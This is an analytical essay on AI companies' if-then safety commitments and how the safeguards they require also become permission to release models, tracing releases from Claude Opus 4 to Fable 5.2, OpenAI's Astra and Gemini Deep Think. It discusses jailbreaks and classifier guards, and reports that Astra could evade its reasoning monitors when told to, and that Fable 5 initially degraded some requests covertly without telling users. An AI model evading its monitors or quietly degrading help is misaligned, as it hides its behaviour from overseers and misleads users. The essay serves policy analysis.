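# If-Then Safety Commitments as Permission to Deploy AI Models

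## What an if-then commitment requires and what it permits

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether those models could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. Since 2023, several companies have published policies that tie their next steps to the results. These policies usually take the form of if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company will not release it, or even develop it further, until specified safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from such a model, for example a filter on its answers or protection against theft of the model. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is called the capability threshold.

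The company that makes an if-then commitment usually also decides whether it has met the conditions. If it decides that it has, the commitment allows it to release the model. This permission is not a legal license, and it is discussed less than the commitment's requirements.

### A model that could advise a novice

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." A company that makes this commitment also says it will delay deployment, development or both if it needs time to prepare the mitigations. Karnofsky's example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it to kill, but a widely available model with the same knowledge would provide expert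 advice to anyone who asked.

Karnofsky calls the trigger a tripwire. In the example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He roughly specifies the person as having a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and says "substantial" might mean better than 10 percent. He doesn't define "catastrophically damaging" precisely, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

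Researchers can't test for this ability directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices build and release a real weapon. They can instead give people laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model written questions about biology and chemistry, which is cheap. A model that does badly on the written questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests show the capability is near.

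The "then" part has two safeguards. The company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice out of it, and may keep the model only where a terrorist is highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Release safeguards depend on secure storage because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo that training, however well it works. Refusals were also far from perfect in 2024, when users could "jailbreak" models, or get round the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue.

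If a developer cannot provide both safeguards, it should not deploy or store the model until it can. Because the rule covers storage, waiting until training ends would be too late, and Karnofsky expects a company would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs. The commitment does not change how developers handle models without the capability.

The example assumes that the benefits of the safeguards outweigh their drawbacks. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) says the expected damage that mitigations prevent should outweigh their expense and other drawbacks, including delays to or restrictions on the model's beneficial uses. The value of releasing the model is therefore considered from the start. He also reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are expensive or take long preparation, since a company can simply install the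 easy ones.

### Where the policies came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published the general proposal in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic (2023) had put the first such policy into effect a week earlier. METR had helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

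That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write policies of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to go on developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. Release under the Seoul text therefore depends on how much risk remains, whereas in Karnofsky's example it depends on what particular safeguards must achieve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

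The companies have revised these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is the second version. A rewrite in February 2026 removed the commitment to pause, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to Anthropic's own list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version, and OpenAI (2026) says it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

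The aim from the beginning was to prepare for serious risks without slowing the technology more than necessary. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests are accurate enough, development halts when dangerous capabilities appear and otherwise continues, so both groups can sign the same document while expecting different things from it. The Carnegie Endowment primer makes the same case for a compromise. It adds that the commitments could lead to a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them.

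In October 2023, within weeks of publishing its proposal, METR edited it because some readers worried that it presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global pause, or company policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the edited text, METR says it does not intend these policies to replace regulation.

### Necessary and sufficient

Take a model that has crossed its threshold. Let S stand for "the required safeguards are in place" and R for "the company may release the model". An if-then commitment can then mean either of two things, or both:

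- R → S. No release without the safeguards, which makes them *necessary*.
- S → R. Release once the safeguards exist, which makes them *sufficient*.

Neither statement follows from the other. In many places a driver must pass an eye test to get a license, but passing it is not enough. Similarly, a company that accepts only R → S could have excellent safeguards and still withhold a model, perhaps because of a danger that no threshold covered.

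Read strictly, Karnofsky's formula contains only R → S. In practice, the difference between a requirement and a permission may be smaller than the logic suggests. A company that has paid to train a model will normally want to sell access to it, so once it removes the one obstacle named in its policy, it will release the model unless someone finds another reason not to. Similarly, "We won't release it until the filter works" states only a necessary condition, but most listeners would conclude that the company will release the model once the filter works.

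The published texts contain phrases of both kinds.

| Text | Safeguards as necessary | Safeguards as sufficient, or leaning that way |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | "too dangerous to continue deploying" | a developer with both protections "could continue deploying" |
| Anthropic, version 1, 2023 | "delay the deployment of new models" | "safely enable their use with appropriate precautions" |
| Anthropic, version 2, 2024 | "will restrict model deployment and further scaling" | "may proceed with deploying and training models" |
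| OpenAI, 2023 | only models at "medium" risk or below after mitigation "can be deployed" | "greenlit for deployment" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "won't deploy these very capable models until" | advisers can "recommend deployment" |

The first version of Anthropic's policy emphasizes what is required more than what is permitted. Its central promise was to pause training or delay release whenever the company's ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. But the policy also includes permission to proceed. It disclaims any goal of prohibiting more dangerous models. In announcing it, Anthropic described solving safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling" and compared the policy to the tests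 that car and aircraft makers run on products they intend to sell.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy explicitly permits release by two routes. Under the first, Anthropic shows that a model is far enough below the thresholds for the existing safeguards to suffice. If it cannot show this, it treats the model as having crossed them. Under the second, it puts the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in place and confirms that the model does not need still stricter ones, after which it "may proceed". The summary at the front uses stronger wording, "will proceed to deployment". According to a footnote on training, the ASL-3 security standard is "alone sufficient to continue training", whether or not the release safeguards are ready. The policy still does not oblige Anthropic to release a model, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide "any deployment-related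 issues" after they have ruled on the safeguards.

OpenAI's frameworks also set out procedures that can end in permission to deploy. The 2023 framework includes a hypothetical case in which a new model scores "high" for its power to persuade people. Deployment stops, staff add mitigations, repeated tests put the remaining risk at "medium", an outside audit confirms the result, and the model is approved for deployment. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group can find the safeguards adequate and recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice. At the most dangerous level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it has not yet done.

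Google DeepMind's wording is harder to classify. In the 2024 version, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company commits to "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if a model reaches a threshold too early. That version also let the company choose mitigations case by case, so it didn't specify exactly what was necessary or what would be enough. The permissive language appears mainly in the statement of purpose. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is "intended" to "enable AI innovation and deployment" consistent with the company's principles, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps almost the same phrase. That is a much weaker basis for S → R than Anthropic's "may proceed".

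Even R → S has exceptions. METR's proposal already allowed for an escape clause. Under this clause, a developer may in some scenarios continue without adequate protections if it thinks its competitors' progress is unacceptably dangerous, has exhausted other ways to prevent it, and openly admits that continuing is no longer safe.

### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, because the measure has made risk-taking less dangerous. This is called risk compensation, and it can offset some, all or more than all of the safety gained. Suppose a driver fits winter tires that cut her chance of a crash on an icy trip from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and she drives faster because she feels safer. If the extra speed raises the chance to 1.5 in 10,000, she loses half of the safety gained. If it raises the chance to 2 in 10,000, she loses all of it, and above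 that she is less safe than she was with the old tires. She may still be content with the result, because she arrives sooner.

An if-then commitment resembles this. A company builds a safeguard and therefore releases a model that its own policy would otherwise have required it to hold back, as Anthropic first did in May 2025. But the driver never wrote down that better tires would mean higher speed, while the company publishes its rule in advance and hopes that the prospect of release will get the safeguard built. It is also harder to know what the company would have done without the safeguard than what the driver would have done without the tires. If the company would have held the model back, the release adds a new risk to the world. If it would have released the model anyway, the safeguard makes that release safer, and there may be no compensation at all.

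The permission to deploy raises two questions. The first is whether it is risk compensation by design, with safeguards leading companies to release models they would otherwise have withheld, and how much of the added safety those releases use up. Theorists have formally modeled when safer systems lead developers to take more risk. The second question is whether the arrangement is acceptable. Answering the first doesn't settle this, because a company could use up part of a safety gain on something worthwhile, such as medical research, or use up very little and still impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

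## Models released under newly activated safeguards, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, on Claude Opus 4. After releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to put these safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. Tests had placed Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to be released under the older ASL-2 protections, which include refusal training and defenses against opportunistic theft of the weights. But Sonnet 3.7 had also improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected its models to approach or cross the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the safeguards ready before its policy might require them, and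 wanted to get started on the repeated revisions it expected to make.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and better than its companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks about acquiring a virus. Experts who red-teamed the model, trying to get dangerous help from it, also found its behavior more concerning. Some of the outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before.

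When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it had not yet determined whether the model could do what the threshold describes. It wrote that it might return to the ASL-2 protections if they turned out to be enough. It had determined only that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up. Sonnet 4 had made more modest gains that did not approach the threshold, so Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

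Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 as a precaution, and wrote in its announcement that the policy allows it to deploy a model under a higher standard even when it is not sure the model needs it. But the policy also requires the higher standard until the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold, so Anthropic could not release Opus 4 under ASL-2 in May. It could either hold the model back until it finished testing or activate the new safeguards and release it. Only the early preparation of those safeguards was voluntary, and it made the second option possible.

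### How classifier guards work

Most of the new protection against misuse came from classifier guards, which are separate language models that check the user's messages and the main model's answers as they are produced, and block a narrow class of harmful content. An attacker who uses a jailbreak to defeat the main model's refusals must therefore also get the conversation past the classifier guard.

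To build the guards, Anthropic first sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, possibly acceptable but related to the threat, and clearly acceptable. The company calls this list a constitution. It then generates artificial prompts and answers for each group and trains language models on them to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest.

Anthropic based the guards on how it thinks an attacker would use a model. The biosecurity experts it consulted said weapons work takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and is usually held up by one or more bottleneck steps. They thought AI would help mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. Anthropic therefore designed the guards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past both the model's own training and the guards. It worries less about jailbreaks that badly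 degrade the model's abilities, because a degraded model is unlikely to help an attacker much. The guards also often block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, though they aren't designed to.

At first the safeguards covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also names chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was considering at the time whether to extend the safeguards to some of these.

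Guards also block some harmless requests, and running them takes a moderate amount of extra computing power, according to Anthropic. Scientists with legitimate projects sometimes need information that an attacker would also want, so Anthropic exempts some organizations from certain blocks. An organization must already have a relationship with Anthropic, which checks that the organization is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic monitors exempted users and can switch the guards back on if it sees signs of misuse.

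Slower monitors back up the guards by examining conversations afterward. They are more accurate because they do not have to keep up with a live exchange, but they cannot stop an answer the user has already received. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks. When it learns of one, it can have a language model write many variations on the attack and then train a classifier to block similar inputs. It expects this process to take days to weeks. Testing before the release turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote that it had found effective fixes.

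ASL-3 also covers theft of the weights. Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers who do not work for a state. One control requires two people to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

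### ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent to paying subscribers. The product can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, the report on tests and safeguards published with a model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was activating the safeguards as a precaution. These included a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model that then judges whether the content is permissible.

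Google's system is designed to give a warning before a model reaches the threshold, which Google calls a critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer before answering, triggered the early-warning alert for help with CBRN weapons, according to Google's model card. The alert does not establish that the model has reached the critical level. Google released Deep Think in August 2025, with added precautions, to subscribers of its most expensive plan.

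The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that multiple companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### The zone of ambiguity

A model is in a zone of ambiguity when the available tests don't support a good argument either that its risk is low or that it is high. Karnofsky's written questions can leave a model in this zone, because one that does well on them may or may not have reached the tripwire.

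In a hypothetical example, one in five of the models a company might build could coach a novice through making a weapon. All of those models pass a written biology exam, but so do half of the others. If a model fails the exam, the company can rule out this danger. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, which is too high to ignore but far from showing that the model is dangerous. If models improve until all of them pass, the exam no longer helps the company identify the dangerous ones. Laboratory trials could narrow the uncertainty, but Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and by then the company has a model it wants to release.

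Under precautionary activation, a company that gets an unclear result switches on the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. If the model later proves harmless, the company has used some computing power and blocked some innocent questions, and it can switch the safeguards off again. If the model proves dangerous, the safeguards are already working. This approach seems sensible, provided the safeguards are about as good as the company believes.

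It also lets the company release sooner, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 while it went on testing.

The method is limited because a company must still show that its model does not need the *next* level of safeguards, which it may not have built. Anthropic ruled out that need for Opus 4, but found the equivalent judgment much harder a year later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to. Early signs in training had concerned the company enough that it spent 24 hours checking the model for behavior that might damage its internal systems before letting staff use it widely, its first such check. Staff got access on February 24 and found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability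 is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it.

Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders or security alerts. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network.

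Anthropic offered the model to roughly 50 organizations, for defensive security work only, in a program called Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to the public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview applies the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy to four areas: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, models that act against their developer's intentions, and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk overall remained low. It expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it made the model generally available, though with substantial uncertainty. Hacking was not among the four areas, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not withhold the model because of the policy's requirements. It therefore did not treat meeting the policy's conditions as sufficient for release.

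Anthropic did set a separate condition when it announced Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to eventually offer Mythos-level capabilities to all its users, provided it had developed new safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. This has the form of an if-then commitment, although Anthropic did not present it as a policy requirement.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and used it to test safeguards against hacking. Opus 4.7 had tested weaker than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity, partly by design. Bathgate reports that Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability without reducing its other abilities. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. The previous model in the series, Opus 4.6, had no such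 blocks. Security professionals with legitimate reasons to make these requests could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic said that what it learned from running the safeguards on Opus 4.7 would help it work toward a broad release of models like Mythos. Quartz also connects the Opus 4.7 release with that goal. Bathgate was not sure the approach would work, since a determined attacker can sometimes get past a model's refusals, and he wanted to see the safeguards tested. He could not remember another developer deliberately trying to weaken one of its leading models.

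### From June 2 to June 9

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, whose members had by then found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would still require highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking ability. It said that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" such safeguards.

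One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic called it a Mythos-class model, more capable than any it had previously made generally available, and said that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model now largely because it felt more confident in the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

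The launch announcement does not mention the June 2 statement, but it says that Anthropic had been improving the safeguards over the past few months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organizations spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to break the safeguards. So the safeguards must already have existed in some form on June 2, and Anthropic may have meant that they were unfinished or that it did not yet have the test results to trust them.

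There is another possible explanation, which I think accounts for more of the change.

The June 2 announcement described the challenge as making safeguards that are "both strong and precise enough", because cybersecurity work can be helpful or destructive. The safeguards on Fable 5 were strong, but Anthropic admitted that they were imprecise. It wrote that its priority had been to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, says that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. If this reading is right, Anthropic met its condition partly by accepting a cruder safeguard than it had hoped for, so users got access earlier but had more requests blocked.

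### What Fable 5 could do and what Anthropic blocked

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 has the full safeguards and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and at launch it was available only to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Selected biology researchers were to get access later.

Anthropic ran many of its tests on the model without the safeguards. On cybersecurity tasks such as writing exploits, the model scored far above Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and modestly above Mythos Preview. Axios reports that in recent testing Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

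Anthropic asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Viruses of this kind carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated models built for work on proteins, even though they had no special training for the task.

The policy now had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it does not cross CB-2. It calls this second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The uncertainty now concerned the next threshold, and Anthropic again added protection without first establishing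 that the model had crossed it.

Fable 5's safeguards were much broader than Opus 4's. The classifiers on Opus 4 blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because Fable 5 had greater scientific ability and might face well-resourced attackers, so it blocked most requests related to biology and chemistry on the new model. Other classifiers covered hacking and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

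When one of these classifiers detects a covered request, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic can therefore withhold particular abilities while releasing the rest of the model. If the classifiers work, a Fable 5 user gets roughly the performance of Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

Tests of the classifiers were encouraging but not conclusive. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester made single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK's AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to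 make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. To help catch them, it also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days.

Anthropic initially hid one safeguard from users. It limited Fable 5's usefulness for frontier AI development because it was concerned about helping other developers build powerful models without comparable protections. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), users would not see these limits, and Fable 5 would not pass the request to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make the model less effective by methods such as altering the prompt. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. By June 11, it had replaced them with a switch to an Opus model, as in the other restricted areas.

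### Changes to the safeguards up to Fable 5.2

The first major change made the safeguards stricter. On June 12 the US government restricted access to both models after learning of a reported bypass, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. The restrictions ended on June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

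Most later changes made the safeguards less restrictive. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes several of these changes, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives September 1 as the release date of Fable 5.1.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | A new classifier blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases, and flags more harmless coding requests | Stricter |
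| August 7 | A narrower biology classifier sends about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model | Looser |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them | Looser |
| September 1 | Eligible business customers may use the model without Anthropic retaining their data | Looser |
| September 1 | New developer accounts lose a means of editing conversations that people had used for distillation | Stricter |

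The August change reduced blocked requests mostly by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, rather than by allowing things Anthropic used to block. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. People asking about their lab results could now get an answer from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

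After the September change in cybersecurity, Anthropic reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributed the drop both to greater precision and to its decision to let Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities. The reported bypass in June had consisted mainly of getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, which Anthropic openly allowed less than three months later. Anthropic had maintained all along that the work in the report was routine and defensive, and that less capable models could do it too. Fable 5.1 was still not allowed to write exploits or test systems by attacking them.

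Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 in biology, though Anthropic judged that it still fell short of the next risk tier, and it had the strongest hacking ability of any model the company had released. Releasing a more capable model with looser safeguards may have been risk compensation, but the count of blocked requests is not enough to tell. If the classifiers had only stopped blocking questions about lab results, loosening the safeguards gave up little or no safety. Allowing the public to use the model to search for vulnerabilities is a larger concession, and its effect depends on whether defenders or attackers make better use of it.

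Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Organizations can apply to use Mythos for security or biomedical work through two verification programs, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

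## How much risk may remain when a model is released

When Anthropic says that strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users, it relies on some standard for how strong they have to be. Such a standard can take three forms:

- A list of safeguards to install. The company meets it by installing them, however well they work. Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard for deployment, reprinted in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), is mostly a list. It asks for a usage policy, a published report on each significant new model, training to refuse harmful requests, checks on the data customers use to fine-tune models, and a channel for reporting dangerous outputs.
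- A test that the safeguards must pass. The company can choose its safeguards, but it has to show that they achieve something, for example that skilled testers can't get detailed weapons advice out of the model.
- A limit on the risk that remains. This states how likely a given harm may be once the safeguards are working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, requires reactor designs with an estimated chance of core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year.

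If a commitment only lists required safeguards, a developer can meet it with a filter that anyone can bypass. A filter that passes a demanding test may still leave too much risk if a great many people attack it or if a single success could kill millions. A risk limit deals with both problems, but someone must then estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

A company that sets a limit on risk must also decide whether the limit applies to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk from the model. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing the model adds to existing risk, such as the risk from competitors' models. A very dangerous model can pose little marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already on sale.

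### The seven ASL-3 criteria

The ASL-3 deployment standard, as it stood when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, required Anthropic to show, by satisfying seven criteria, that its safeguards made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. This target is different from a limit on risk, although Anthropic's description of its policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels" sounds like one.

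| Criterion | What Anthropic must do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the model | Test, decided by argument |
| Defense in depth | Build a series of layers, each meant to catch what gets past the others | List, though Anthropic chooses the layers |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly adds to their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools | Test |
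| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully add to an attacker's ability | Test |
| Monitoring | Say in advance what evidence would show that the system is within "the accepted risk range", and review it regularly | Assumes a risk limit without stating one |
| Trusted users | Set criteria for giving some users fewer safeguards, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance | Test |
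| Third-party environments | Document how models meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's systems | Extends the other criteria |

The ASL-3 standard is therefore mostly a test. Its criteria for red-teaming and rapid remediation come fairly close to a risk limit, because they concern what an attacker could achieve. But they use phrases such as "highly unlikely" where a risk limit would have a number, so two careful people could disagree, given the same evidence, about whether Anthropic had passed.

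The monitoring criterion is odd because it refers to an accepted risk range that none of the seven criteria defines. Anthropic responds with a list of things to watch, including whether effective jailbreaks are publicly available, how long an attacker would need access to the model, and whether buyers would pay more for jailbreaks than its bug bounty does. If a change could materially weaken the case for the safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take appropriate corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic does not say how much risk would fall outside the range.

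### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Seoul and the EU ask for

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff first identify the plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards but says they are not a definitive checklist. Its advisory group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This standard has the form of a risk limit, but it gives no figure for how improbable such harm must be. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

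OpenAI has since applied these words to a much more capable model. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that OpenAI's Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for that level when it wrote the framework. It now required protection against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model, and concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It released the model two days later.

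Part of the evidence was a set of jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, a large improvement over the 59 percent refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To work out the probability of severe harm from Astra's 8.5 percent failure rate on these tests, OpenAI would also have to estimate how many people would attack, how often its other safeguards would stop them, and how much damage the rest would do.

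OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI said that these tests were adversarial and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, so the standard may soon change.

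Google DeepMind also uses a risk limit without a number. Under its 2026 framework, it releases a model that has reached a misuse threshold only after an internal body finds the residual risk acceptable. That body can consider how well the mitigations work, how widely the company plans to offer the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models can do. For a model at a critical capability level, the company also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants mitigations to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". The acceptable level may therefore depend partly on how much the safeguards would hold back innovation.

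The companies also measure risk against different baselines. Google DeepMind defines dangerous capabilities by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it can take competitors' models into account when it decides on a release. It could find that a model is dangerous, because a novice would learn far more from it than from a library, and also that releasing it adds little risk, because the novice could learn the same things from a rival's model. OpenAI defines its biological threshold against the tools available in 2021 and then reviews what other developers have deployed. In its safeguards report, Anthropic measured harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so a rival's careless release in 2025 would not reduce the risk that Anthropic attributed to its own model.

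The Seoul commitments contain the plainest risk limit. Companies promised to proceed only if residual risks would stay below set thresholds, but each company chooses its own. METR similarly describes the companies' policies as ways of keeping risks at an acceptable level.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes accepting the risk a formal step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the Code, illustrates the acceptance criteria. OpenAI divides each kind of risk into tiers, assesses which tier a model has reached, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty, for example through precautionary activation. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigations. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them. Another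 framework, hosted by METR (2025), follows much the same sequence.

These criteria require more explanation from a company than "sufficiently minimize" does, but they don't set a number for how much risk may remain either. OpenAI's tiers for weapons and hacking describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological threat. The document covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower severity threshold than the one in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of several of these harms, but the document gives no probability at which the company would refuse to release a model.

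### Anthropic's case for its safeguards

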